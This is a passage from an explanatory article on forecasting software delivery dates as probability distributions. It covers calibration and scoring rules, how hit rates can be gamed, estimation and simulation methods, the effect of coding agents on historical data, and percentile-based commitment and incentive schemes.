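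The three rows below it are points on a calibration plot, which has the stated probability along the bottom and the share of dates that held up the side. A calibrated forecaster's points should lie close to the diagonal. With a full curve for each job, a company can plot many more points. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, used 100 evenly spaced probability levels. A point below the diagonal means the dates were too early. Ruth's P50 is well below the diagonal at 20%, but with only five jobs, a calibrated forecaster would score that low or lower 19% of the time.

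Good calibration plots show how far chance alone could move the points. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes bars, calculated from the binomial distribution, that show where a calibrated forecaster's results are likely to fall. For 20 dates given with 80% confidence, a 90% bar runs from 13 to 19 hits, or 65% to 95%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses a similar band around the whole curve. Points outside the band suggest that the errors are more than noise. Few people would guess that the bar is so wide, and a spreadsheet can calculate it in one line, so calculating it is better than relying on gut feeling, which Entropic Thoughts considers good enough.

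Pinball loss scores one percentile date at a time. For a P80, each week late costs 0.8 and each week early costs 0.2:

loss = 0.8 × (T − q) if T is later than q, and 0.2 × (q − T) otherwise,

where q is the quoted date and T is the actual one, both in weeks from the start. On job 4, Ruth's P80 was 15.4 weeks and the work took 14, so she loses 0.2 × 1.4, or 0.3. On job 5 the work ran 3.4 weeks past her P80, and she loses 2.7. Owen loses 7.0 on that job. For a P90 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Statisticians generally recommend this measure for percentile forecasts, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009).

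The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole curve. For every possible date t, it takes the forecast probability F(t) that the work will be complete by then and compares it with what happened, which is 0 before the work finished and 1 afterwards. It squares the difference and adds up the results over all dates:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt.

The score is in weeks, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the ordinary error, so a company can compare curves with single-number estimates. Someone who said "ten weeks" for all five jobs would score 5.2, against Owen's 3.6. Owen knows no more about the individual jobs, but he scores better because his forecast includes how uncertain he is.

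A team that gives only a few percentiles can average the pinball losses for those percentiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* how this worked for forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths. Forecasters gave a median and 11 ranges, and twice the average loss came close to the CRPS.

Large jobs dominate scores measured in weeks. Job 5 accounts for about two-thirds of Ruth's total pinball loss. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, recommends using logarithms when the quantities vary widely, so that being wrong by a factor of two adds the same penalty on a two-week job as on a 50-week one. On a logarithmic scale, job 5 accounts for a little under half of Ruth's loss.

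Greenberg also found, while testing an online training program, that people dislike such scores. A forecaster can lose points even when the range contains the actual value, because any width lowers the score. Someone who gives an enormous range to admit knowing nothing gets a terrible score, though many people would expect zero. A team will probably find the hit rate easier to discuss and can keep the scores for comparing methods.

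### How to game a hit rate

An engineer who wants 80% of ranges to hold can manage it without knowing anything about the work, by saying "between one day and ten years" for four jobs and "exactly three weeks" for the fifth. Jørgensen and colleagues made much the same point in 2004, with the example of someone who only guesses but makes nine out of ten ranges extremely wide.

Checking the average width as well exposes this trick but not a subtler one. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two doctors whose patients recover within four years 60% of the time and within five years 80% of the time. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three-quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and tells a randomly chosen quarter that they will recover immediately. Both are right 60% of the time. Bob's ranges are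 narrower on average, at 3.75 years to Alice's four, even though a quarter of his patients get a useless answer.

A method can do something similar without anyone intending to cheat. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods that gave 95% ranges. All three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The method with the narrowest ranges got them partly by giving a single value when the uncertainty was greatest. A software company using such a method would give a single date for the projects that most need a range.

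A proper scoring rule prevents these tricks from paying off. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Pinball loss is proper, and the ten-week curve shows why an engineer gains nothing by exaggerating:

| Date quoted as the P80 | Expected pinball loss |
| --- | --- |
| 10.0 weeks | 2.6 |
| 15.2 weeks (the honest P80) | 1.9 |
| 19.0 weeks | 2.1 |
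| 30.0 weeks | 3.8 |
| 19.0 weeks eight times in nine, "today" the ninth time | 2.9 |

The last row shows Bob's trick. It gives a hit rate of exactly 80%, but its expected pinball loss can't be lower than that of honest quotes. Every quote has an expected loss of at least 1.9, so no mixture of quotes can average less.

Pinball loss is the earlier model of an engineer's incentives with deliberately chosen penalties. The company sets the penalty for each week quoted at one fifth of the penalty for each week late, which makes the P80 the best estimate to give.

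The score protects only weakly against small exaggerations. Padding the P80 from 15.2 weeks to 19 raises the expected loss by only about 0.2 weeks, which an engineer who fears a late delivery will accept. The score also stops being proper in practice if the engineer's boss punishes late dates separately, and paying people by their scores creates further problems.

### Better calibrated, but wider

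Judging forecasts on informativeness as well as calibration can change which method looks best. To show this, Jørgensen used data on 28 professionals at Norwegian software organisations who estimated 30 completed maintenance tasks. All gave the most likely effort for each task. One randomly chosen group also gave a 90% range. The others stated the probability that the actual effort would fall between half and double their estimate, and Jørgensen used a lognormal curve to convert each answer into a 90% range. Everyone saw the actual effort after estimating each task.

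| Group average | Gave a 90% range | Gave a probability for half to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate compared with stated confidence | 24 points too low | 2 points too low |
| Relative width | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Correlation between width and error | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CRPS | 4.28 | 3.92 |

The second group, which was asked for a probability, was much better calibrated, but its ranges were also wider. For a ten-week job, the average range would be roughly 5 to 19 weeks in the first group and 4 to 23 in the second. Wider ranges did not go with larger errors in either group. The second group's CRPS, a score that combines calibration with narrowness, was only 8% better.

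The two-point gap may also be slightly off. It includes one person listed at 25 points above 90%, which no hit rate can reach.

Individual results show why a company shouldn't rely on the CRPS alone either. One participant's 90% ranges contained the actual value only 10% of the time, the worst calibration of all 28. That person's CRPS was still better than the group average because the estimates themselves were unusually accurate, but the ranges would have been a poor basis for a contingency budget. Jørgensen's candidate for the best estimator overall had the best CRPS but would have ranked as only average on calibration.

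When calibration and narrowness conflict, a company should probably put calibration first. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out this principle in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, where they call narrowness "sharpness". In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the 90% ranges of a forecaster with full information contained the outcome 90.0% of the time, and those of a forecaster who, like Owen, gave the same forecast every time contained it 90.7% of the time. The fully informed forecaster's ranges were 29% narrower.

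### Work that the team cancelled, cut or hasn't finished

All these measures go wrong if the record leaves out awkward cases. Suppose a company starts 100 jobs like the ten-week one on the same day, with perfectly calibrated forecasts, and reviews the finished ones after 12 weeks. About 64 have finished. Of those, 50 met their P50 date, a hit rate of 78%, and all 64 met their P80 date. The forecasts look far too cautious because the slow jobs aren't in the record yet.

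The remedy is to count each forecast only once its date has passed, whether or not the job has finished. After 12 weeks, all 100 P50 dates have passed and 50 of them were met, which matches the forecast rate of 50%. None of the P80 dates has passed, so none counts yet. This leaves out 64 certain hits, because counting them now and the misses later would bias the record until the last job was complete.

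A job still running after its P80 date is already a miss, and its pinball loss grows until the job finishes. If a job with a P80 of 15.2 weeks is unfinished at week 20, the loss will be at least 3.8.

Cancelled work needs the same treatment. Suppose a team gives P80 dates for 25 jobs, cancels five and delivers the other 20, 17 of them on time. The team reports a hit rate of 85%. But four of the cancelled jobs had already passed their P80 dates. Counting those as misses lowers the hit rate to 17 out of 24, or 71%.

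The fifth job was cancelled before its date, so nobody knows whether the date would have held. Leaving it out may make the forecasts look better than they were, because managers tend to cancel projects that are going badly. It is safer to calculate the hit rate both ways. Counting the job as a miss gives 68% and counting it as a hit gives 72%, a small difference. If ten jobs had been cancelled, the two figures would be far apart, and the team couldn't tell from its record whether its forecasts were calibrated.

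Changes in scope are harder to handle. For one feature described at Surfing Complexity, the upper end of the estimated ranges was extremely high, mostly because it allowed for optional work that the engineer later postponed. The final result was therefore for a smaller job than the one estimated. A team that drops features whenever a P80 date approaches could achieve an excellent hit rate without being able to forecast anything.

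This is why the invoice forecast lists the work it covers. If the team drops PDF export in March, it should close the original forecast, mark it as rescoped and issue a new one for CSV alone. The original dates count as hits only if customers can also export PDFs by then. Added work needs a new forecast too, or people reading the record will blame the developers for a delay caused by a feature someone else requested. The team should also report how many forecasts it closed this way, because a hit rate of 80% means little if half the jobs changed before their dates arrived.

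A team can also make its forecasts look better than they are by updating them every week and scoring only the last version, because a forecast made a day before the work is finished is easy to get right. The team should keep every version and decide in advance which ones to score, such as the first forecast and the one made halfway to the original P50. It should average the scores for the two sets separately, as Bracher and colleagues advise for forecasts made at different distances from the outcome, because the early forecasts have larger errors and would otherwise dominate the average.

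## How can a team produce such a forecast?

The best-supported way to forecast a date is to start from how long similar finished work took, then adjust for what is different this time. Most teams have too few records to rely on history alone, so they also need a good way to ask people for probabilities. Simulation can turn either kind of information into a range of dates, but the range will be far too narrow if the simulation treats tasks as independent when they aren't.

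### Ask how likely the work is to miss a date

If a manager asks someone for a range they are 90% sure of, the range will usually be too narrow. The manager can instead name a limit and ask how likely the work is to exceed it. In the experiment with 30 maintenance tasks, people who stated a probability were much better calibrated than people who gave a range. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* reports a test of the same idea on real projects.

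Over about 18 months, two Norwegian companies randomly assigned one of two estimation questions to each of 70 projects. For 47 projects, the estimators gave a 90% range for the effort. For the other 23, they gave the most likely effort, then the probability that the work would take more than half that amount and the probability that it would take less than double that amount.

The 90% ranges contained the actual effort only 74% of the time. With the other question, average confidence was 88%, and the ranges contained the actual effort 87% of the time. With 23 projects, a match this close is partly luck, but these projects also had larger estimation errors (36% on average, compared with 22%), which should have made overconfidence worse.

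Jørgensen suggests two reasons. People can answer the second question from memory, because someone who recalls that one project in ten ran over by half can say 10%. The estimator also doesn't choose the limit, so a wide range no longer makes them look incompetent.

The same question works for dates, although these tests covered only hours. For the ten-week job, a manager could ask how likely the work is to be unfinished after 10, 15 and 20 weeks. An engineer with the ten-week curve in mind would answer 50%, 21% and 8%, which puts the P80 just past 15 weeks.

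Neither question helped much in telling risky projects from safe ones. Jørgensen tested only wide limits and thinks the advantage may disappear with narrow ones. The limit in the question can also act as an anchor. A question about ten hours halved the estimates of Løhre's developers. The manager should therefore get the engineer's own P50 first, and should not use the date the business wants as the only limit.

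### Combine several people's ranges

Averaging several people's single-number forecasts usually makes them more accurate. A review of 30 studies cited by Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, put the average gain at 12.5%. Averaging ranges worked much less well for the 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project. Jørgensen and Moløkken compared three ways of combining the four ranges in each team:

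| Method | Team ranges that held | Average width, divided by the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the minimums and average the maximums | 0 of 5 | 0.64 |
| Take the lowest minimum and the highest maximum | 2 of 5 | 1.85 |
| Discuss the work and agree on a range | 2 of 5 | 0.60 |

Averaging cancels errors when some guesses are too high and others too low, but nearly everyone here had guessed too low. Using the lowest and highest guesses as the team's range helped only the two teams that already had one member whose range included the actual hours. One team's range ran from 110 to 2,300 hours and still didn't include them. Discussion worked as well as taking the extremes and produced ranges a third as wide.

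One project is weak evidence that discussion works in general. A team that tries it should include people with different jobs in the discussion. Each person should write down a forecast beforehand, so that the first person to speak doesn't anchor the rest.

### Build the range from past errors

A team that has kept its old estimates can use their errors to set a range for a new one. Jørgensen and Sjøberg describe the procedure in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*. The team picks finished jobs whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one, calculates how far off each estimate was, and applies the same spread of errors to the new estimate. If 90% of similar jobs took between 0.67 and 2.5 times their estimates, a new estimate of 100 hours gets a 90% range of 67 to 250 hours.

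A team can do this for dates without any software. Suppose nine similar jobs had these actual/estimate ratios, in order:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6.

If the next job resembles these nine, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the ten ranges below, between and above their ratios. It therefore has a 50% chance of being at most 1.2, an 80% chance of being at most 1.9 and a 90% chance of being at most 2.6. For a new estimate of eight weeks, the P50 is 9.6 weeks, the P80 is 15.2 and the P90 is 20.8.

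A team needs at least nine past jobs to forecast a P90 date. It needs 19 for a 90% range with both a minimum and a maximum, because 18 of the 20 gaps formed by 19 ratios lie between the lowest and the highest.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tried the method on records of 145 software jobs. They grouped the jobs by size and by how the company had estimated them, then forecast each job from the others in its group. The 60% ranges contained the actual result 58% of the time, and the 90% ranges did so 85% of the time. When they assumed that the errors followed a bell curve, the 60% ranges contained the actual result 81% of the time. Those ranges were too wide because the real errors clustered more tightly around zero than a bell curve allows.

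They also compared the method with judgment. Thirteen professionals estimated ten maintenance tasks, with feedback after each, and the comparison used the last five:

| How the 90% range was made | Hit rate | Median width, divided by the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The professional's own judgment | 68% | 1.3 |
| The professional's estimate, with a range from that person's past errors | 82% | 2.8 |
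| A statistical model based on lines of code | 80% | 6.0 |
| The same model's estimate, with a range from its past errors | 80% | 1.6 |

Ranges based on past errors were better calibrated but much wider than the professionals' own. When the researchers lowered the confidence level until these ranges also contained the actual result 68% of the time, their median width was 1.7, still wider than the professionals' 1.3. The professionals evidently knew something about each task that wasn't in their error records. The figures for the statistical model are based on only five forecasts.

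The method fails when the old errors are a poor sample of what could happen next. For example, several of the nine jobs may have been late because of the same supplier, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest giving such jobs less weight. Ratios near 1 can also mislead, because the team may have cut those jobs down to fit the estimate, and the next customer may not accept cuts.

### Start from similar projects

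Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the outside view. It needs only the actual durations of similar projects, not their old estimates. In Kahneman and Tversky's original five-step procedure, the forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, finds their average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the new project, judges how well such estimates usually predict the outcome, and moves the estimate towards the class average, further if such estimates predict poorly.

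For example, suppose similar features took 14 weeks on average and an engineer's intuitive estimate for a new one is eight. If such estimates had no predictive value, the forecast should be 14 weeks. If they were perfect, it should be eight. A team that puts their value halfway between would say

14 + 0.5 × (8 − 14) = 11 weeks.

To get a P80, the team needs the spread of the class as well as its average. The simplest approach is to use the class's own P80 for every new project, as Owen did in the previous section, but the resulting ranges are wide.

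*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with common alternatives, including simulation and earned value management, which forecasts the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. The comparison concerns project management in general, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for a software team.

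The hard part is choosing which class of past projects to compare against. A broad class such as "all our projects" gives a wide range, and a narrow one such as "invoice exports by these two developers" may contain only one project. A team should choose the class before looking at the durations, and include projects that went badly.

### History or a more detailed specification?

Managers often respond to a bad estimate by asking for a more detailed specification. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) tested whether this works better than showing people how long the work took before.

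The participants had to find the two numbers in a grid of 16 that add up to 100, and do this for ten grids. They estimated the total time first, and earned money for both accuracy and speed. The basic instructions didn't mention that the numbers had decimals, which made the task look much easier than it was. Some participants also learned the average time that an earlier group had taken, either before estimating or after a first estimate that they could then revise. Others saw a sample grid, decimals included, but no past average. The analysis covers the 130 people who finished:

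| Information given | Average estimate | Average time taken | Average size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instructions | 601 seconds | 1,093 seconds | 725 seconds |
| Basic instructions, past average before estimating | 798 | 914 | 275 |
| Basic instructions, past average after a first estimate | 814 | 986 | 425 |
| Sample grid, no past average | 1,149 | 1,144 | 1,012 |

The sample grid removed almost all of the bias, leaving the average estimate only five seconds off. But individual estimates ranged from a couple of minutes to almost two hours, so the typical error was no smaller than with the basic instructions, and only the past average reduced it.

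People's confidence was about the same in every group, so a manager could not have used it to pick out the better estimates.

The past average came from people doing exactly the same task, and no software team has a reference class that good. Still, the people who had the past average made smaller errors without knowing about the decimals, because the earlier group's times already included the extra time the decimals took.

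### The three-point formula

Many project managers use a formula from PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The estimator gives a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b for each task, and the manager calculates

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6 and standard deviation = (b − a) / 6.

The manager then adds up the means of the tasks on the longest chain to get the mean of the total. The manager also squares those tasks' standard deviations, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the standard deviation of the total. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation gives the percentile dates.

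The formula works only if a and b are close to the true extremes, and as Jørgensen and Sjøberg point out, PERT offers no help in finding them. Suppose an engineer has the ten-week curve in mind and gives its P10 and P90 as the minimum and maximum:

| Values given | PERT mean | PERT standard deviation | PERT's P90 | Real chance of finishing by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3, 7.8 and 19.0 weeks (P10, mode, P90) | 9.2 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 12.2 weeks | 65% |
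| 3.1, 7.8 and 32.0 weeks (P1, mode, P99) | 11.0 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 17.2 weeks | 86% |

With the more extreme values, the formula does fairly well. But people rarely give such values, even when asked to be 99% sure.

PERT has two other weaknesses when a project has many tasks. It follows only the longest chain of tasks, which leaves out the chance that a shorter chain will finish last. The Brazilian team may have made this mistake with its two parallel five-day jobs. PERT also adds the squared standard deviations, which assumes that the tasks vary independently.

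### Simulate the schedule

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces the formula with many random trials. The computer draws a duration for each task, works out when the project would finish, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The P80 is the date by which the project finishes in 80% of the trials. Unlike PERT, a simulation can follow every chain of tasks at once and doesn't need to assume a bell curve.

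A simulation can draw its values from people's judgment or from records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Software Project Duration* (Connor, 2016) describes a spreadsheet tool that can simulate a project from uncertain effort estimates, so a small company can use it for unusual work with no history. But if the estimators' ranges are too narrow, the range of simulated dates will be too.

Joel Spolsky, who co-founded the software company Fog Creek, uses each developer's own record. The procedure in Joel on Software's *Evidence Based Scheduling* has developers split the work into tasks of at most 16 hours, estimate each one and record how long it takes. Dividing the estimate by the actual time gives what Spolsky calls a velocity, so 0.5 means that a task took twice as long as estimated. In each trial, the computer divides every new estimate by a velocity drawn at random from that developer's past:

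| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate in hours | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 38 |
| Velocity drawn | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Simulated hours | 6.7 | 16 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 32 | 71.3 |

The computer then converts the hours to dates, allowing for holidays and working hours, and takes the date on which the last developer finishes. Developers leave the clock running when someone interrupts them, so the velocities already allow for interruptions. A new developer gets an invented record of widely varying velocities until they have completed about six real tasks.

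The velocities can't account for tasks nobody has listed, so Spolsky adds separate time for new features, integration and debugging. He calls the resulting schedules "extremely reliable" but gives no test results, and his company sold a product that included the method.

A team can also skip the estimates and simulate from throughput, the number of items it finishes in a day or week. In each trial, the computer draws past weeks at random and adds up the items finished in them until the total reaches the number remaining. This assumes the remaining items are a similar mix to the finished ones.

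In *An analysis of Monte Carlo simulations for forecasting software projects*, Miranda, Faria and colleagues (2021) used a similar method that draws from the times between completed items. Across ten projects, the average error in the delivery dates was 32%. In five forecasts of effort, the average error was 20%, compared with 134% for the developers' own estimates. Forecasts were more accurate with at least 20 past items. These are errors in single forecasts, so they don't show whether an 80% date would be met 80% of the time.

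*Monte Carlo Simulations, Accuracy, and Unplanned Work*, by two members of a Hitachi Energy team, describes a release that came later than forecast because the list of items grew. On 22 March 2023, the team had 29 items left, and its simulation gave a release date of 9 April. By that date the team had finished 36 items, more than forecast, but it had also been adding new ones, mostly bugs. It released the software on 25 April, after finishing 63 items.

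The simulation had forecast the team's speed reasonably well but not the amount of work. When the team reran it with all 63 items, a total nobody could have known in March, it gave 26 April as the 85% date.

The team then also simulated the arrival of bugs from past records. Using only data from before 22 March, it forecast 16 new bugs by 9 April and a release on 17 April. This was still eight days before the actual release, partly because the forecast left out bugs that would arrive between 9 and 17 April. Repeating the calculation until the date stopped changing would have put the release around the end of April, if bugs kept arriving and the team kept finishing items at roughly the forecast rates.

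### When tasks run late together

Spolsky's method draws a new velocity for each task, so a slow draw on one task doesn't make a slow draw on the next more likely. In a real project, one cause, such as an unfamiliar codebase or a developer's illness, can slow many tasks at once. Ignoring this is the most serious mistake in simulation because the output looks precise and the mistake isn't visible in it.

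Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another. Each task's duration follows the same distribution as the ten-week job, scaled down to a median of one week, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. A manager who adds up the most likely durations gets 7.8 weeks. If the task durations vary independently, the project has less than a 2% chance of finishing by then.

The P90 depends heavily on how much of the variation the tasks share. In this table, "30% shared" means that a common cause accounts for 30% of the variance in the logarithm of each task's duration:

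| Variation shared by all ten tasks | P50 | P80 | P90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (independent) | 11.2 weeks | 12.9 weeks | 13.8 weeks |
| 30% | 10.8 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| All (late together) | 10.0 | 15.2 | 19.0 |

The average is 11.3 weeks in every row. When the tasks are independent, quick ones usually offset slow ones and the total stays close to the average, but when they are late together, nothing offsets the delay. If a team assumes independence but the tasks are late together, it has only a 74% chance of meeting the date it calls a P90.

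Splitting the work more finely makes the mistake worse. If the team divides the same project into 100 tasks, each with a median of a tenth of a week, and still assumes they're independent, the P90 falls from 13.8 weeks to 12.1 even though the team has learned nothing new. Small tasks are still useful for finding forgotten work, but they shouldn't narrow the range this much.

Project totals vary far more than they would if tasks were independent, as the overruns on the 89 internal applications showed. To allow for this, a simulation can draw one finished project at random in each trial, multiply every task estimate by that project's overall actual/estimate ratio, and then add the smaller variation between tasks. A throughput simulation can draw blocks of several consecutive weeks, so that bad weeks stay together. The team should compare the spread of the simulated totals with the spread of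 its past projects. If the simulated spread is much narrower, the simulation is probably missing a cause that affects many tasks or weeks at once.

### When history stops being a guide

All methods based on past records assume that the next job will go roughly as earlier ones did. Coding agents, which can write and change code with little supervision, have made that assumption less safe.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times with firms that had not yet adopted them. After a firm adopted agents, its developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of work items that reached users rose only slightly. That increase could be chance, and the data rule out one of more than 12%.

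Review had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that large gains in coding shrink before release because people still have to do other parts of the work. Agents have improved since the period that Chen and Stratton studied, so the bottleneck may be a different size today.

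A team that measures only coding speed will forecast dates that are too early. Suppose a ten-week job used to need five weeks of coding, two of review and three of other work. Agents let the developers code 30% faster, which cuts coding to 3.8 weeks. But review grows to 2.5 weeks, so the job takes 9.3 weeks. If the team had divided the whole ten weeks by 1.3, it would have forecast 7.7 weeks.

Spolsky's timesheets could lead to this mistake if developers stop recording time when they finish the code. A team can avoid it by timing work until it is live for users and recording coding and review separately to see which has changed.

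The team should also give recent jobs more weight. Spolsky discards results older than six months, but reducing their weight gradually wastes less data. For example, the simulation could draw a job from three months ago half as often as one from today, and a job from six months ago a quarter as often. This weighting shrinks the effective sample. If the team finishes two jobs a month, its weighted records hold about as much information as 17 equally weighted jobs, however far back they go.

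A short record calls for a wider range. Jørgensen and Sjøberg give a standard statistical correction for this, which a team can apply to the logarithms of its durations:

P90 = median × e^(t × s × √(1 + 1/n)),

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, n is the number of jobs and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. With a median of ten weeks and s of 0.5, the P90 is 19.7 weeks if the team has 20 recent jobs and 23.2 weeks if it has only five. With unlimited data it would be 19.0.

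The correction accounts for the small sample, but not for doubt about whether the new tools have changed the work. A team that is unsure can run half its trials under each assumption. Suppose it thinks the median is equally likely to have stayed at ten weeks or to have fallen to 7.7 weeks, which assumes the whole job speeds up as much as the coding. The combined forecast has a P50 of 8.8 weeks and a P90 of 17.0. The P90 is closer to the 19.0 weeks forecast without a speed-up than to the 14.6 weeks forecast with one, because most of the late finishes come from trials that assume no speed-up. As jobs done with the new tools go live, the team can shift more of the trials to whichever assumption fits those jobs better.

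## How can an organisation ask for dates without spoiling the forecast?

An organisation can let a manager choose the promised date from the engineer's forecast, pay people for accurate forecasts, or get forecasts from people who have no stake in the date. It can also train engineers to resist pressure, or stop asking them for estimates. The evidence for these approaches is uneven, and the strongest comes from outside software.

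| Arrangement | What managers have to do | Evidence | How people could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate the forecast from the promise | Choose a percentile and accept the misses that come with it | Costs of large public projects in Norway | Managers pick whichever percentile gives the date they wanted |
| Pay for accurate answers | Set three payments and leave them alone for years | Economic theory | Engineers pad now to get an easier date next time, or meet the date with worse work |
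| Ask people who don't own the date | Let staff see bad news about projects | Betting markets at three large companies | Project members bet on their own project |
| Train engineers to defend estimates | Listen to their reasons | One experiment with 32 people | Engineers defend padded estimates equally well |
| Stop estimating | Fix the time or money and let the features vary | Practitioners' own accounts | Teams split work into smaller items |

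### Let the manager choose the percentile

A manager can take over deciding how safe a promised date should be. The engineer gives a distribution of completion dates (the P50, P80 and P90 are enough), and the manager picks the date to promise.

The cheapest date for the company to promise is the one it has a probability of 1 − b/a of meeting. This is the formula for the engineer's best quote in the earlier model, but b is now the company's cost for each week promised and a is its cost for each week late. If a later promise costs $5,000 a week in lost sales and a late delivery costs $25,000 a week in penalties, the manager should promise the P80, which is 15.2 weeks for the ten-week job. If the penalty is only $10,000 a week, the manager should promise the P50, but the engineer's forecast stays the same.

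Rough figures are good enough. With the $25,000 penalty, the expected cost is about $121,000 for promising the P50, $104,000 for the P80 and $109,000 for the P90, so a manager who overestimates the penalty and promises the P90 instead of the P80 adds only about $5,000 to the expected cost. Some dates can't move. If the software is for a trade show in week 15, the manager can see from the curve that it has a 79% chance of being ready, and can ask for a second forecast for a smaller product if that is too low.

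A launch that depends on several teams needs a higher-percentile date from each team. If three teams each promise their P80 date and their delays are independent, there is only a 51% chance that all three will be ready on time. To give the launch an 80% chance, each team would have to promise its P93 date.

The manager has to accept that one P80 date in five will pass with the work unfinished. An engineer who is blamed each time will soon start labelling P95 dates as P80. Managers can cheat too, by looking at the dates before choosing the percentile that gives the date they wanted. Writing down the two costs before the engineer gives any dates makes this harder.

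### Public projects with stated percentiles

Norway uses this approach for the cost of large government projects, including digital ones expected to cost more than 300 million kroner. The rules are in the Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025). Parliament normally approves a ceiling at the P85, minus savings the project could make by dropping items on a prepared list. The agency that runs the project normally gets a lower target, the P50. External consultants check the estimates before parliament votes.

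The percentiles have been fairly accurate. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 41% of 94 projects cost less than their P50 target and 74% cost less than their budget, which was roughly the P85. Perfect calibration would give 50% and 85%. A calibrated forecaster would miss the first figure by that much about 6% of the time, so chance alone could explain that gap, but it probably can't explain the second. Part of the second gap may arise because the prepared list of savings puts the budget somewhat below the true P85. Even so, these forecasts are much better calibrated than developers' 90% ranges usually are. However, they cover costs rather than dates, and the external checks may have contributed as much to their calibration as the use of percentiles.

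The American space agency NASA adopted a "joint confidence level" in 2009 because it had long struggled to predict the time and money that space projects need, according to its inspector general, NASA OIG. NASA (2012) defines this level as the probability that a project will meet both its cost and its finishing date. Projects should plan for 70%, and anyone who approves a lower level must justify it in writing, according to GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration’s Schedule Management Handbook*. This rule makes it harder to pick a convenient percentile without anyone noticing.

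A 70% chance of meeting both the cost and time targets requires more than a P70 for each, unless cost and time always overrun together. If cost and time were independent and equally risky, each target would need to be about a P84. The date on the ten-week curve would therefore fall between 13.0 and 16.3 weeks.

A common objection is that people will soon hear a P80 as an ordinary date. "An 80% chance by 20 April" becomes "20 April", just as the Brazilian customer took "around fifteen days" to mean exactly fifteen. This does little harm with customers, because they wanted a single date to plan around and the P80 already contains a margin. It does more harm if the team treats 20 April as its target.

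Norway and NASA both use two figures. The Norwegian agency works to the P50, while parliament holds it to the P85. At NASA, the project holds a reserve up to the 50% level and headquarters holds the reserve between 50% and 70%, according to a chart in *The Efficacy of NASAs Joint Confidence Level Policy* (Prince, 2019). A software manager can give the customer the P80, plan the team's next job from the P50 and record both. However, a team can't save unused weeks the way headquarters can keep unspent money.

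### Pay for an honest answer

Soviet factory managers had much the same reason to mislead their planners as engineers have to pad their estimates. A manager who understated what the factory could produce got a lower target and a bonus that was easier to earn. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a 1971 reform meant to stop this.

Under the reform, planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory then stated a target of its own, and three payments adjusted the bonus:

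- **β** for each unit by which the factory raised the tentative target.
- **α** for each unit it then produced above its stated target.
- **γ**, as a deduction, for each unit by which it fell short.

The scheme requires α < β < γ. The factory then earns more for a unit it promises and delivers than for one it delivers without having promised, and it loses more for failing to deliver a promised unit than it earned by promising it.

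Suppose the factory considers promising one more unit. This earns β for certain. If output turns out to be above the target, the factory loses α, because the extra unit no longer counts as a surplus. If output falls short, it loses γ. Let F be the probability of falling short. The best target is where the gain and the expected loss balance:

β = α(1 − F) + γF, so F = (β − α)/(γ − α).

The factory should state that percentile of its output as its target, which gives it a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of meeting the target. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β and α to be at least 30% below β. If both gaps are exactly 30%, the chance is 50%, so the factory should report its median output.

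For dates, a week sooner takes the place of an extra unit of output. Suppose a manager proposes 12 weeks for the ten-week job, with a $5,000 bonus. The engineer can state a different date, gaining $200 for each week earlier than the proposal or losing $200 for each week later. Each week that the work finishes before the stated date adds $100, and each week of lateness costs $600. The best date to state has a (600 − 200)/(600 − 100) = 80% chance of holding:

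| Date the engineer states | Bonus for finishing exactly then | Expected bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.7 weeks (P30) | $5,860 | $3,390 |
| 10.0 weeks (P50) | $5,400 | $3,850 |
| 15.2 weeks (P80) | $4,360 | $4,190 |
| 19.0 weeks (P90) | $3,600 | $4,090 |
| 30.0 weeks | $1,400 | $3,220 |

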